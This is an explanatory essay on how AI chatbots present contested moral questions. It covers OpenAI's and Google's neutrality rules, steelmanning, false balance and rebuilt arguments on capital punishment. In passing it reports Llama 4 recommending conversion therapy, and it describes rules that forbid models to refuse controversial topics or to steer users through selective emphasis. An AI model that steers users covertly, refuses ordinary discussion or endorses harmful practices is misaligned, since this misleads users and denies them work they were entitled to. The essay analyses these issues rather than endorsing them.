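# Presenting the strongest arguments on contested moral questions without false balance

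## What does it mean to argue every side of a moral question without giving a verdict?

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini moral questions. Some are easy, but others are contested, meaning that informed people give opposing answers and defend them with reasons. One example is whether governments should abolish capital punishment. A chatbot can give a verdict by stating which answer is correct, decline to discuss the matter, or present the best cases for and against abolition and leave the conclusion to the user. OpenAI and Google have both published instructions that steer their chatbots towards the third approach.

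Arguments about contested moral questions combine factual premises with moral ones. One common argument for keeping capital punishment is that executions deter murders that long prison sentences would not, and that a state may kill a murderer if this saves innocent people. Researchers can test the factual premise about deterrence against crime figures, but no crime figures could settle the moral premise about what a state may do. A common argument for abolition also combines a factual premise, that courts sometimes convict innocent people, with a moral one, that a state which knows this must not impose an irreversible penalty. Some arguments rest almost entirely on a moral premise, such as that certain murderers deserve to die. Someone who supports the death penalty for that reason can learn that executions deter nobody and see no reason to change her mind.

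Steelmanning a position means stating it in its strongest form, one its holders would accept as their own. A steelman of the case for capital punishment must include the argument that some criminals deserve to die, even if the writer finds deterrence easier to discuss. False balance means presenting positions as similarly well supported when they are not. An answer can create false balance even if every sentence is true, if its layout leads readers to think two cases are about equally good when one is much weaker.

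### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. The first version dates from May 2024, and the default behaviours listed in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* already included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which announced a February revision, stressed users' freedom to explore and debate ideas. The version published on 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) contains detailed rules on neutrality. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, but no change to the neutrality rules. Both revisions deal largely with teenage users, and the August one also clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises.

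Under those rules, the model should answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, according to the evidence. On a moral question, it should generally give context, including laws, social norms and the views of different cultures, "without taking a stance". OpenAI gives the example of whether euthanasia should be legal. Capital punishment is not among its examples but resembles euthanasia closely enough for the same approach to apply, since some countries allow it, others forbid it, and thoughtful people defend both policies.

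OpenAI's Model Spec makes an exception for "fundamental human rights violations". If a user asks whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal, the model should state clearly that these are wrong. The Spec gives no test for distinguishing such questions from ones like euthanasia, and any test would probably be a moral judgement itself. Many opponents of the death penalty hold that execution violates the right to life. If they are right, capital punishment falls under the exception too, so a neutral answer about it assumes that they are wrong on this point.

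When a topic has several sides, the model should give the strongest arguments for each position and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy comes closest to demonstrating this. The case for higher taxes takes 54 words and covers revenue for public services, a better life for poorer citizens, and fairness, because the wealthy can more easily pay. The case against takes 64 words and covers reduced investment and growth, weaker incentives to innovate, and money moving to tax havens. The answer ends by describing the choice of tax rates as a balance between revenue, economic effects and values.

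This summary is competent but does little to illustrate proportion. Nearly all its claims are factual premises that economists can study, but it doesn't include how large the effects are or how good the evidence for them is. Fairness, the one openly moral premise, appears on only one side, though opponents of such taxes also have a fairness argument, that people are entitled to keep what they earn. The two sides get roughly equal space, which is proportionate if they have roughly equal support, but readers can't check that from the summary.

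In the examples on affirmative action, the policy of favouring members of disadvantaged groups in areas such as university admissions, a user asks what the model itself believes. OpenAI approves two replies, neither of which gives a verdict. In one, the model says it has no opinion, offers to present varying perspectives and asks why the user wants to know. In the other, it calls the topic complex, gives supporters and critics a sentence each, and asks for the user's view.

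This neutrality is a default that users and developers can switch off. A user who wants an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys should get one, without a lecture on the drawbacks. A developer who builds a product on OpenAI's models can instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply to the same question about belief then begins with "No". OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it requires an explicit instruction to keep the change of viewpoint "transparent and legible". When a developer gives that instruction, the change is clear to the developer, but the person reading the answer may not know about it, as OpenAI concedes in the Spec.

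The model should answer plainly when a question has "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", and avoid what OpenAI calls false neutrality. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say "Yes, of course they should!" Replying that this is a complex question with many perspectives counts as a violation. Someone will dispute almost anything, and bothsiderism is the mistake of treating the dispute itself as evidence that the matter is unsettled.

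In a related example, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person (refer to them by the wrong gender) to stop a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer. OpenAI's approved answer is "Yes", and it counts both "No" and a paragraph about the complexity of the matter as violations. People disagree bitterly about misgendering, but the imagined stakes are so lopsided that the usual dispute hardly bears on the answer. To follow the rule, then, a model has to judge whether the particular question has a defensible answer on the other side, however heated the topic. This requires some ability to assess moral arguments, even if the model will usually keep its assessment to itself.

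OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts, by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", or by refusing to engage with controversial topics. An answer on capital punishment with four paragraphs on wrongful convictions and one line on the victims of murder would break this rule even if it stated no verdict. Refusing to answer would also break it, since OpenAI regards a refusal to discuss a polarising subject as an implicit endorsement of the status quo. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) similarly defines political bias to include both political opinions that the model presents as its own and "asymmetric coverage", which means one-sided emphasis where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Applying either standard requires somebody to decide which viewpoints are "legitimate"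 or, in the Spec's wording, "valid".

OpenAI wants its models to behave this way, but they do not always comply. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the company's models on 596 prompts drawn from every part of the Spec that concerns text, and used another model to grade the responses. The older GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These rates combine neutrality with safety, honesty and style, and Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

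### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* gives much shorter instructions. Gemini should convey no particular opinion unless the user tells it to, and should respond with a range of views if a user asks for its opinion. On potentially divisive topics, which for Google include moral beliefs, it should offer "a balanced presentation of multiple points of view". In one example where the sides are plainly unequal, a user requests arguments that the moon landing was fake. Gemini should explain that the claim is not factual and supply the facts, but also note that some people believe it and give their popular arguments. That seems a sensible way to handle a false factual claim, but Google offers no similar example for a weak moral argument and no rule on proportion like OpenAI's. Google has gone further on elections. Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot*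 (2024) reported that Gemini was to avoid altogether the question of whom to vote for in the next US presidential election, and to refer people to Google's search engine.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted Llama to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" (quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025). Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* quotes more of the statement, including the aim of responding to different viewpoints "without passing judgment". Neither passage covers what Llama should do when one side has a much weaker case.

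xAI, Elon Musk's company, has taken another line with its chatbot Grok. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced a July 2025 change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis", and a user who asks about its preferences should get its "own reasoned perspective". That leaves room for a verdict where OpenAI and Google want their models to hold back.

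### Reasons for withholding a verdict

OpenAI's main reason for withholding verdicts is respect for the user. It writes that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity", and that an assistant exists "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Its 2026 post adds that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That remark is about obeying instructions, but the concern also applies to giving verdicts. OpenAI doesn't expect more capable models to remove the difficulty, because it thinks intelligence alone isn't enough to know which trade-offs to make in ethics.

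Respect for autonomy is, by itself, a weaker reason to withhold a verdict than it seems. People form opinions partly by hearing other people's, and a friend who explains what she thinks about the death penalty does not take away anyone's ability to disagree with her. A chatbot differs from the friend mainly in its reach. OpenAI's systems interact with hundreds of millions of users. When a newspaper columnist gets a moral question wrong, readers can find opposing columnists in the same paper, but one model could give the same mistaken verdict to everyone who asks, in private conversations where nobody else is present to disagree.

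An AI's reach is a better argument for withholding a verdict, but it applies equally to misleading presentation, because an answer that makes a poor case look good reaches the same hundreds of millions of people. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, warns that language models can change people's votes and proposes a way to measure neutrality. Researchers would survey people on each side of an issue, ask whether an answer represents their view fairly, and choose the answer with the highest level of approval shared by all sides. This would protect each side from caricature. It would protect the reader less well, because people with a weak case may approve only of answers that hide the weakness. The Center accepts that the results will not always be ideal and recommends the method as a default when more specific knowledge is lacking.

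### How neutrality can mislead

GLAAD, an American organisation that campaigns for LGBTQ people, has made the main complaint against neutrality about conversion therapy, the attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. GLAAD's June 2026 report lists Llama 4's recommendation of the practice among its harms, according to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026). In an earlier statement, which The Advocate reprinted, GLAAD objected to "both-sidesism" that puts "junk-science" on a level with established research. It said this is "not only misleading – it legitimizes harmful falsehoods", and pointed out that all major medical, psychiatric and psychological bodies have condemned conversion therapy.

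The complaint is persuasive, largely because the dispute involves factual premises. Whether conversion therapy works and whether it harms people are empirical questions, and a model can report the research accurately without giving a moral verdict. A contributor to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2024 version, argued that a model should separate empirical claims from value judgements and make conflicts of value explicit, instead of just presenting "both sides". That would meet much of GLAAD's objection, but it would not help where the weak part of a case is its moral premise, as in a defence of slavery. In such cases, OpenAI has the model drop neutrality altogether.

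Capital punishment falls somewhere in between, and here OpenAI's rules can conflict. Suppose the evidence for deterrence turns out to be thin. Under the rule on strongest arguments, a model should make the case for the death penalty as well as its ablest defenders could, but under the rule on proportion, it should give that case less attention. If it builds up the cases for and against and stops there, readers won't learn that one of them relies on weak evidence. If it trims the weaker case, it may no longer be presenting the strongest version, and supporters of the death penalty can accuse it of the selective emphasis that OpenAI forbids.

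It is also unclear how much to trim, because the popularity of a view doesn't show how well the evidence supports it. Evidence has hardly any bearing on the argument from desert. OpenAI's examples include questions with one acceptable answer and questions with two sides of similar standing, but none where both sides have a defensible moral case and one is clearly weaker.

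## What is the strongest version of an argument one does not hold?

Under OpenAI's rules, a model should give the strongest arguments for each position, but OpenAI does not explain how to find them. Someone who opposes the death penalty has no reasons of her own for supporting it, so she has to start from what supporters say and improve on it without turning it into something they would not accept as their own.

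John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason for learning the strongest opposing arguments in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). A student of geometry can learn a theorem without hearing anyone deny it, because there is nothing to say on the wrong side. In morals and politics, Mill thought, people have to weigh the reasons on both sides, and someone who doesn't know the opposing reasons has no ground for preferring her own opinion. He argued that people should hear arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and know them in "their most plausible and persuasive form", rather than rely on a teacher's summary with refutations attached. Where an important truth has no opponents, he recommended imagining some and giving them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find.

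A chatbot is more like the teacher in Mill's *On Liberty*, who relays opponents' arguments, than like someone who believes them. But capital punishment has many real defenders, and on Mill's view a writer making the case for it should start with their arguments and invent others only where those leave gaps.

### Charity, steelmanning and two tests

Philosophers who follow the principle of charity prefer a coherent and rational reading of a speaker's words to a foolish one, where the words allow it. Neil Wilson named the principle in 1958–59 while working on the narrow problem of how to tell whom a speaker means by a name such as "Caesar". In arguments, the principle mostly helps with vague statements. If a supporter of the death penalty says that murderers should die, she might mean all murderers or only the worst. A charitable reader assumes she means only the worst unless something else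 she says rules that out.

Steelmanning goes further than charity. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) explains that charity applies only when a reader has to choose between plausible interpretations, while steelmanning "involves intentional editing" whether or not the original was ambiguous. Suppose the supporter says plainly that executions deter every kind of murder. A charitable reading can't change that claim, but a steelman can replace it with the claim that executions deter some planned murders.

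A writer who edits an opposing argument needs some way to tell whether it is still the other side's argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised four rules for critics, which he credits to the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reprints them from one of Dennett's books. A critic should first restate her target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." She should then list points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything she has learned from the target. She may criticise only after that.

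Dennett, in *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, admits that critics can't always meet the standard in the first rule. He recommends the rules largely because they win the target's respect, so the target listens to the criticism. That matters less when someone asks a chatbot about capital punishment, because no target is present. But Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, writes that although people almost never follow the first rule, and it may often not be worth the effort, following it is very valuable to a reader who wants a quick impression of where a debate stands. A user who asks for the best arguments on both sides is often that kind of reader.

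The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter test on Econlib (2011), the ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its proponents would. The name comes from the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Caplan was responding to the liberal economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested joining a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal, and Krugman would face the same test among libertarians. The judges need to hold the view being imitated because, as one reader commented under the post, a liberal posing as a conservative would probably fool other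 liberals more easily than conservatives.

A statement can pass Caplan's test without being strong, because the test only shows that the statement is recognisable. If most supporters of the death penalty said only "an eye for an eye", an impostor could pass by saying the same. Rapoport's first rule is stricter, since the opponent has to prefer the restatement to her own words.

### Rebuilding the case for capital punishment

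Dennett and Caplan explain how to judge a restatement of an argument, but not how to write one. One workable procedure is to find the conclusion, supply the premises that the argument's proponents leave unstated, replace weak premises with better ones they would accept, check that the conclusion follows, and answer the most obvious objection. "An eye for an eye" is a good test case because it leaves so much unstated.

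The saying is vague about policy. Someone who quotes it might want courts to execute everyone who causes a death, including careless drivers, or might only want governments to keep the death penalty for the worst murders. An argument against abolishing capital punishment only needs to support the second, more modest position.

The unstated premise seems to be that a punishment should copy the crime. Taken literally, this would have the state rape rapists, and it gives no guidance on how to punish tax fraud. Most people who quote the saying would probably accept replacing this premise with the idea that a punishment should be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime.

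Proportion alone doesn't get to the conclusion, however. A country could rank crimes and punishments in the same order and put life imprisonment at the top, so that the worst murderers received the worst punishment without a single execution. A defender has to add that life imprisonment is too little for some murders, perhaps because the murderer keeps what he took from his victims, such as friendships and the chance to make something of the years ahead. The defender also has to claim that the state should act on what people deserve, and that nothing more important stands in the way. The full argument is then:

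1. People who freely commit serious crimes deserve punishment in proportion to the gravity of what they did.
2. For the gravest murders, death is proportionate and no lesser punishment is.
3. A state should keep the punishments that criminals deserve, unless a weightier reason forbids it.
4. No weightier reason forbids executing the gravest murderers.
5. Therefore, states should keep capital punishment for the gravest murders.

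An opponent will object that, by this reasoning, the state should torture murderers who tortured their victims. The defender can reply that a decent state must not do certain things to anyone, whatever he deserves, and that torture is one of them. The opponent will say that execution is another. Their disagreement depends on this point, and neither side has made a mistake in reasoning.

The repair also has a drawback. Immanuel Kant, perhaps the most famous retributivist (someone who justifies punishment by what criminals deserve), would probably have thought that the words "unless a weightier reason forbids it" concede too much. He thought that a society about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons, even though nobody would be safer for it.

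The deterrence argument is usually just the claim that executions prevent murders. By itself this would also justify framing an innocent person and executing him as an example, if that frightened enough potential murderers. A careful defender excludes this by borrowing a little from retributivism:

1. Capital punishment prevents some murders that long imprisonment would not.
2. The innocent people it saves outnumber the innocent people whom courts execute by mistake.
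3. Execution does the gravest murderers no injustice.
4. If a punishment does the guilty no injustice and saves more innocent lives than it costs, a state should keep it.
5. Therefore, states should keep capital punishment for the gravest murders.

The first two premises are factual, and if either is false, the argument fails. Ernest van den Haag, an American scholar who defended the death penalty, offered a version that can hold even if we are somewhat unsure whether executions deter murder. He thought it better to risk executing murderers without deterring anyone than to risk the deaths of innocent people whom executions would have saved.

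Whether this is a good bet depends on the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in ten chance that capital punishment saves 20 people a year, and that courts execute one innocent person every two years. The expected gain is two innocent lives a year and the expected loss is half a life, so the bet looks good. Now add a one in ten chance that executions make a society more brutal and cause 20 extra murders a year. That cancels the expected gain, leaving only the loss from wrongful executions. The bet therefore requires less proof of deterrence, but it still requires evidence.

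### Rebuilding the case against it

People often argue against capital punishment by pointing out that courts convict innocent people. But courts also send innocent people to prison, where some of them die, and hardly anyone wants to abolish prisons. A strong version has to explain why execution is different:

1. Any state that regularly executes people will eventually execute someone innocent.
2. A court can release and compensate a wrongly imprisoned person, but it can do nothing for a dead one.
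3. Long imprisonment protects the public about as well as execution does.
4. If imprisonment protects the public as well, a state must not accept the irreversible killing of innocent people in order to punish guilty ones more severely.
5. Therefore, states should abolish capital punishment.

The claim that imprisonment protects the public as well as execution does contradicts the deterrence argument, and research could in principle settle which is right. The moral premise is a reply to retributivists, who may accept all the facts and still think that justice for the worst murderers is worth a small risk to the innocent.

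Defenders of the death penalty often reply that courts could reserve it for cases of certain guilt, such as a gunman who is filmed carrying out a massacre and then confesses. Abolitionists can answer that courts are already supposed to convict only beyond reasonable doubt, and that the same fallible police, witnesses and juries would decide which cases were certain. This is a good answer for most murders, but not for the filmed massacre, where nobody seriously doubts who did it. The risk of wrongful conviction is therefore a better argument for making executions very rare than for abolishing them.

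Another argument for abolition is about the power of the state. In its crude form, that the state has no right to kill, it would also rule out armed police and national defence, which many opponents of the death penalty accept. A better version concerns only people whom the state already holds:

1. Governments sometimes misuse their powers against opponents and people with little influence.
2. Misuse of a power to kill prisoners is exceptionally harmful, because the dead cannot appeal, give evidence or campaign against the government.
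3. A state can protect the public without this power, by keeping murderers in secure prisons.
4. A state should not hold an exceptionally dangerous power that it does not need for protecting the public.
5. Therefore, states should abolish capital punishment.

Abolition would still hinder a tyrant who wanted to bring the death penalty back, because he would first have to change the law and find judges willing to apply it, which takes time and attracts attention. This argument is less convincing in a country where the government already controls parliament and the courts.

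Unlike the argument from wrongful executions, the argument from state power still applies to the gunman on film. An abolitionist can grant that he is guilty, and even that he deserves to die, and still deny that any government should have the power to kill him. The argument from state power may therefore be the better one to put to a convinced retributivist, even if wrongful convictions come up more often in public debate. A side's most common argument may not be its best, because arguments spread partly by being short and vivid, as "an eye for an eye" is. A model that only collects what people usually say could miss the arguments that would hold up under criticism.

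All four arguments are valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Validity is easy to achieve, because a writer can fill almost any gap in an argument by adding a premise. Checking for it is still useful because it reveals premises that people tend to leave unsaid, such as the retributivist's assumption that nothing outweighs desert.

### When improving an argument misleads

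Scott Aikin and John Casey, two philosophers who study argumentation, think that improving an opponent's case can be as misleading as caricaturing it. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), they describe a television interview with Eric Cantor, then a leading Republican in Congress. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly said that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes, and Cantor denied it. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower after Reagan's years in office than before, a more defensible claim than the one Cantor had made. The blogger also accused Stahl of dishonesty. This defense made Cantor's position look better than it was and made Stahl look ignorant.

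Aikin and Casey call this an iron man, by analogy with the straw man, a distorted version of an argument that is easy to knock down. They don't object to all such improvements. They accept that people learn more from the best opponent available, even one they have to construct, and that generous interpretation can help underrepresented groups get a hearing. It can also help students, as in their example of a student who objects to John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. The student says this is impossible because people who know nothing about themselves can't know what they will want. His professor restates the objection as the view that social relations make us who we are. The student probably didn't mean anything so sophisticated, but the restatement shows him how to develop his thought.

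Aikin and Casey suggest four signs that improving an argument has become a fallacy. The argument may be unlikely to be relevant or successful. Repairing it may take time that more important issues need. Taking the speaker seriously may encourage more bad arguments, which is why they advise against feeding internet trolls. Finally, the repair may make earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man. When Aikin and Casey presented the idea at a conference, the commentator James Freeman largely agreed with their thesis but thought the examples were poor, according to The Non Sequitur's report *OSSA Day 3*. In the abstract of *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), Aikin and Casey add that the line between proper and improper strengthening helps to define the limits of open-mindedness.

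For an answer about capital punishment, the most useful of these signs is the one about critics. Suppose a user pastes in a cousin's post that says only "an eye for an eye", along with someone's reply that we don't rape rapists, and asks who is right. If the model presents the five-line argument from desert as what the cousin meant, the person who replied seems to have missed the point, when she responded to what the post said. If the user instead asks for the best case for keeping the death penalty, the model can properly give the same five lines, because it isn't attributing them to anyone who said something else.

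A model can also build an iron man for a position that belongs to no particular speaker, by adding a premise the position's supporters reject, leaving out an objection they cannot answer, or changing the conclusion. For example, it might defend keeping the death penalty in law as a symbol while never carrying it out. Critics will find less to attack, but supporters of executions want executions, so the model has made their case look better by arguing for something else. Some positions have no strong version that their holders would accept. Someone who applies the procedure honestly to a defence of slavery will end up with a weak argument, and should not keep editing it until it looks respectable.

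### Does a steelman replace what people believe?

The most common complaint about steelmanning is that writers try to improve a view by replacing it with something closer to their own. Rob Bensinger, a writer on LessWrong, collected several versions of this complaint in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He prefers the ideological Turing test (the "ITT" of the title), as long as it tests whether people can describe others' beliefs and reasoning correctly, not whether they can imitate their jargon. He argues that what a person believes is a factual question, and that a steelman can obscure the answer. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who finds that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, saying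 that a steelman often turns out weaker than the argument it was meant to improve.

That can happen because the writer judges strength by her own assumptions. *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*, another LessWrong post, imagines an ancient Roman reading a modern progressive. If he charitably translates everything into Roman terms, he will keep finding his own beliefs in the text and come to think they are more popular than they are. Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in a 2016 post, with an example about a Marxist and a liberal. One reader concluded from it that people who look for the version that seems strongest to them can miss the most important insights in the original.

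In the capital punishment debate, this could easily happen to the argument from desert. A writer who regards desert as a primitive idea may sincerely believe that deterrence is the best case for the death penalty, and present only that. A reader who finds the evidence for deterrence unconvincing may then decide that supporters have no case, without having seen the reason many of them hold. The same can happen to abolitionists who believe that every person keeps a right to life, whatever he has done. They would oppose executions even if courts never made mistakes and governments never abused their powers, but neither of the abolitionist arguments set out above includes that belief. An answer that stopped there could lead their opponents to think that fixing the courts and the government would change these abolitionists' minds, when it would not.

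Zack Davis defends steelmanning in his reply to Bensinger, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Davis is usually more interested in whether a claim is true than in what somebody else thinks about it. If a critic's objection is flawed but a repaired version would expose a real error in Davis's view, he wants to see the repaired version. He compares this to the way programmers routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own. He concedes that people who think they are steelmanning sometimes produce worse arguments than the originals, and that asking them to pass an ideological Turing test is then a good remedy.

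*In favor of steelmanning* (Addison, 2023) goes further and accepts that "strongest" should mean strongest according to the person doing the steelmanning. Addison imagines that he is sad and a friend urges him to get a dog. Most of the friend's reasons don't persuade him because he doesn't much like dogs, but one does strike him: a dog makes the house feel less empty. He concludes that he should get a cat. His friend might well disown that argument, but Addison has still learned something from it. He compares a steelman to fan fiction about someone else's idea.

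Addison's approach is fine for someone working out her own opinion in private. It suits a chatbot's answer less well, because the user will take "the case for capital punishment" to be the case that its supporters make, and usually has no supporter there to correct the chatbot. A comment under Davis's post sensibly suggests that steelmanning "is best for positions rather than for people". Someone who wants to know whether the death penalty is right needs the best arguments, whoever thought of them, but if she wants to understand why her father supports it, she needs his reasons.

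Many users will want both a steelman and a faithful summary, and the two camps disagree less about this than their titles suggest. Addison thinks people should say when they are offering a steelman instead of a summary, and Bensinger's main worry about steelmanning goes away if people treat it as a separate goal from describing someone's view accurately. A model can follow both by writing that supporters often appeal to "an eye for an eye", and that a more careful version of the argument relies on proportion.

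### Endorsement by holders and resistance to critics

To check whether a steelman has succeeded, a writer can ask people who hold the position whether they accept it as theirs, as Rapoport and Caplan would, or show it to critics and see how much of it withstands their objections. The two tests often give the same result, but a steelman can pass either one and fail the other, as happens with some versions of the case for capital punishment.

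| Version of the case | Would holders accept it? | How does it do against critics? |
|---|---|---|
| "An eye for an eye", taken literally | Some would, at first | Badly, because it implies that the state should rape rapists |
| The five-line argument from desert | Most retributivists probably would, though not Kant | Well, though critics can reject its moral premises |
| Deterrence as the whole case | Only those who support executions for their effects | It depends on the evidence about murder rates |
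| Keeping the penalty in law but never using it | Hardly any | Very well, because it gives up executions |

A writer who listened only to critics would end up defending the symbolic death penalty, because critics are easiest to satisfy when the writer claims less. But people who hold the view may happily endorse a slogan, or an inflated estimate of how many murders executions prevent, and they have little reason to ask for the objections. It therefore makes sense to let them rule out versions that aren't theirs, and then to choose the remaining version that stands up best to criticism.

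Supporters of the death penalty also disagree among themselves. Kant's followers and people who care only about deterrence would reject each other's arguments, and a blend might satisfy neither group. Giving each argument separately is better than looking for one statement that every supporter would accept. The same applies to abolitionists who object to all executions on principle and those who mainly distrust the courts.

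Critics may call an argument weak because they dislike its moral premises. Someone who thinks nobody deserves to die will reject any retributive case for the death penalty. It is fairer to count an argument as failing only if critics can find a false factual premise, a gap in the reasoning, or an implication that its own holders can't accept. By that standard, the literal "eye for an eye" fails because it implies that the state should punish rapists with rape, which its holders don't accept. The argument from desert passes, even though many critics find its second premise repugnant.

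## Why does presenting two sides suggest that they are equally strong?

Someone who reads a five-line case for keeping capital punishment next to a five-line case for abolishing it will probably think the question is close, even if the writer never says so. She may be right, but she might well think the same if one case were much weaker, because she is judging partly by the layout.

### From disagreement to doubt

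Aikin and Casey, the philosophers who warned against iron men, have also analysed bothsiderism. In their main example, two friends argue about how many gods exist. Hector believes in the twelve Olympians and Xena is an atheist, so Hector suggests that they agree on six. This is absurd, because people can't form a belief by bargaining. But Janus, a bystander who knows little about gods, overhears them and sincerely concludes that there are about six, because he assumes that both friends are exaggerating and that the truth lies somewhere in between.

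Aikin and Casey divide this kind of reasoning into two phases. In the first, Janus infers from people's disagreement that the evidence must be conflicting, incomplete or hard to interpret, because he thinks they would have stopped arguing if it clearly favoured one answer. In the second, he decides to be cautious. He might split the difference, suspend judgement, refuse to take sides, or insist that everyone keep talking. He goes through both phases without examining any reason for or against believing in any god.

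At her confirmation hearing for the US Supreme Court, Amy Coney Barrett agreed that COVID-19 is infectious and that smoking causes cancer. When Kamala Harris asked whether climate change was happening, Barrett declined to answer and called it "a very contentious matter of public debate". Aikin and Casey accept that judges have professional reasons to keep quiet about policy, but they think Barrett also treated the controversy as a sign that the science was unsettled.

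They concede that the inference is sometimes sound. If two good doctors examine the same patient and disagree, the patient can reasonably conclude that her case is difficult. The inference fails when something else explains the disagreement, such as incompetence or bad faith. A person who knows only that people disagree can't tell which explanation is right. This gives anyone with a weak case a reason to keep arguing. It also rewards exaggeration, since Hector could claim that there are 24 gods and Janus would then settle on twelve as the midpoint.

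Suspending judgement also has practical effects. Aikin and Casey quote the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who observed that there will always be reasons on both sides, so people who refuse to decide until no objections remain have in practice decided to leave things as they are. On capital punishment, that would mean keeping executions in Texas and abolition in France.

### What a balanced report implies

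Janus overheard the argument himself, but a newspaper reader or chatbot user gets an account from someone who chose to include both sides. That choice gives her a further reason to think that both deserve attention. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, by the philosopher Giulia Terzian, examines what people can reasonably conclude from the choice.

She imagines finding an unsigned painting among her late grandmother's belongings and taking it to two art historians. One says it is by a famous painter and the other says it isn't. She knows nothing about art and has no reason to trust either historian more, so she sensibly leaves the matter open. Then she imagines reading about a similar dispute in a newspaper. The reporter doesn't mention that one of the historians used a method that the vast majority of art historians consider unreliable. The two situations look the same to her,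 so she leaves the matter open again, with no way of knowing that the evidence is much stronger on one side.

Philosophers call evidence about the quality of other evidence higher-order evidence. Terzian's main example is a 2018 programme on BBC Radio Cambridgeshire, which planned a debate titled "Is climate change real?" Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, refused to debate Philip Foster, who denied climate change, and another guest took Read's place. Terzian argues that the BBC gave its listeners two misleading pieces of higher-order evidence. Inviting Foster made him look credible, and staging a debate made the evidence look divided. Few listeners could assess the climate data themselves, and many relied on broadcasters like the BBC to learn what scientists thought. Listeners who came away unsure whether climate change was real had committed the fallacy of bothsiderism, but this may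 have been rational given the evidence they had.

Unlike a radio listener, a chatbot user can ask which side has the better evidence. But she will only think to ask if she suspects that the answer left something out.

Terzian explains the effect using the idea of implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it. Someone who says that some of the prisoners were guilty implies that others were not, because listeners assume she would have said "all" if that were true. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people generally expect speakers to be cooperative, which includes being truthful and relevant and giving as much information as the listener needs, but no more. Suppose a news network reports that one guest says climate change is real and another says it isn't. They can't both be right, so someone who only wants to know about the climate has received more than she needs. She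 assumes the network had a reason for including the second guest, most obviously that his view is worth considering or that experts are divided.

The network might instead have wanted to expose the second guest as unreliable, assuming that its audience already knew the science. Terzian therefore calls the misleading message an audience-implicature, the philosopher Jennifer Saul's term for something that listeners reasonably infer although the speaker didn't mean it. She still blames the network, because such inferences are predictable and a broadcaster that ignores them is at least negligent.

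How strongly a chatbot's two-sided answer suggests that the sides are equal depends on what the user asked. If she requested the best arguments on both sides of capital punishment, she knows why the second case is there and can infer little about its merits from its inclusion. If she asked whether the death penalty is wrong, she has more reason to take a two-sided answer as a sign that the question is close. OpenAI's rules strengthen that inference because they direct the model to answer some questions plainly, such as whether slavery should be legal. A user who has seen it do so can reasonably suppose that it would also have told her if the case for executions were clearly weaker. If a chatbot gave two sides on every question, its users would learn less from its answers, but they would also have less reason to infer anything from the format.

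### How newspapers covered climate change

The best-known figures on false balance come from Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*. They sampled 636 articles on global warming that the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised human causes, which the researchers considered closest to scientific opinion. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and another 6% stressed doubts about it. Coverage largely matched the science in 1988 and 1989 but diverged from it in every later year, as the subject became more political and a small group of sceptics became prominent in the news.

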